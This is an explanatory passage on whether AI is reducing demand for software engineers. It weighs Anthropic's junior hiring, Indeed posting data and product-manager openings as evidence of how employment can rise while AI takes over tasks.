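Amodei expected Anthropic to need fewer junior engineers before most companies did, so its hiring would be a useful check. No public count seems to compare its engineering hires or vacancies at each level in January 2026 with those at the end of the year. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether it has started hiring fewer juniors.

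Anthropic's total headcount would be weak evidence because the company is growing so fast. If it had six times as much engineering to do as a year earlier, and AI made each engineer four times as productive, it would still need 50% more engineers. A shift from junior to senior hires would be more informative, but it wouldn't show how much of the work AI was doing, since a company that can attract almost anyone may prefer experienced people.

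### How employment can rise while AI takes over tasks

Similarly, across the whole industry, if customers buy enough additional software when it gets cheaper, companies will need more engineers even though AI does most of the work on each project. Recent job postings are consistent with this but don't prove it. Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings fell most between 2022 and 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but those occupations have generally recovered most over the past year. Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, told a conference that demand was growing fastest in the most exposed sectors, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. More than 47% of software postings in April mentioned AI.

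Some of the new demand for software engineers may come from the AI boom rather than from cheaper software. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase in software postings. Many of these jobs presumably involve building AI products or adding AI to employers' systems. That work could shrink if companies cut their spending on AI, regardless of what the models can do by then.

Rachitsky found that technology companies' openings for product managers, who decide what a team should build, had grown 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. One would expect this if writing software were taking less work and choosing what to write were becoming the bottleneck. Actual hiring of product managers hasn't risen, but it has held up much better than hiring of engineers.
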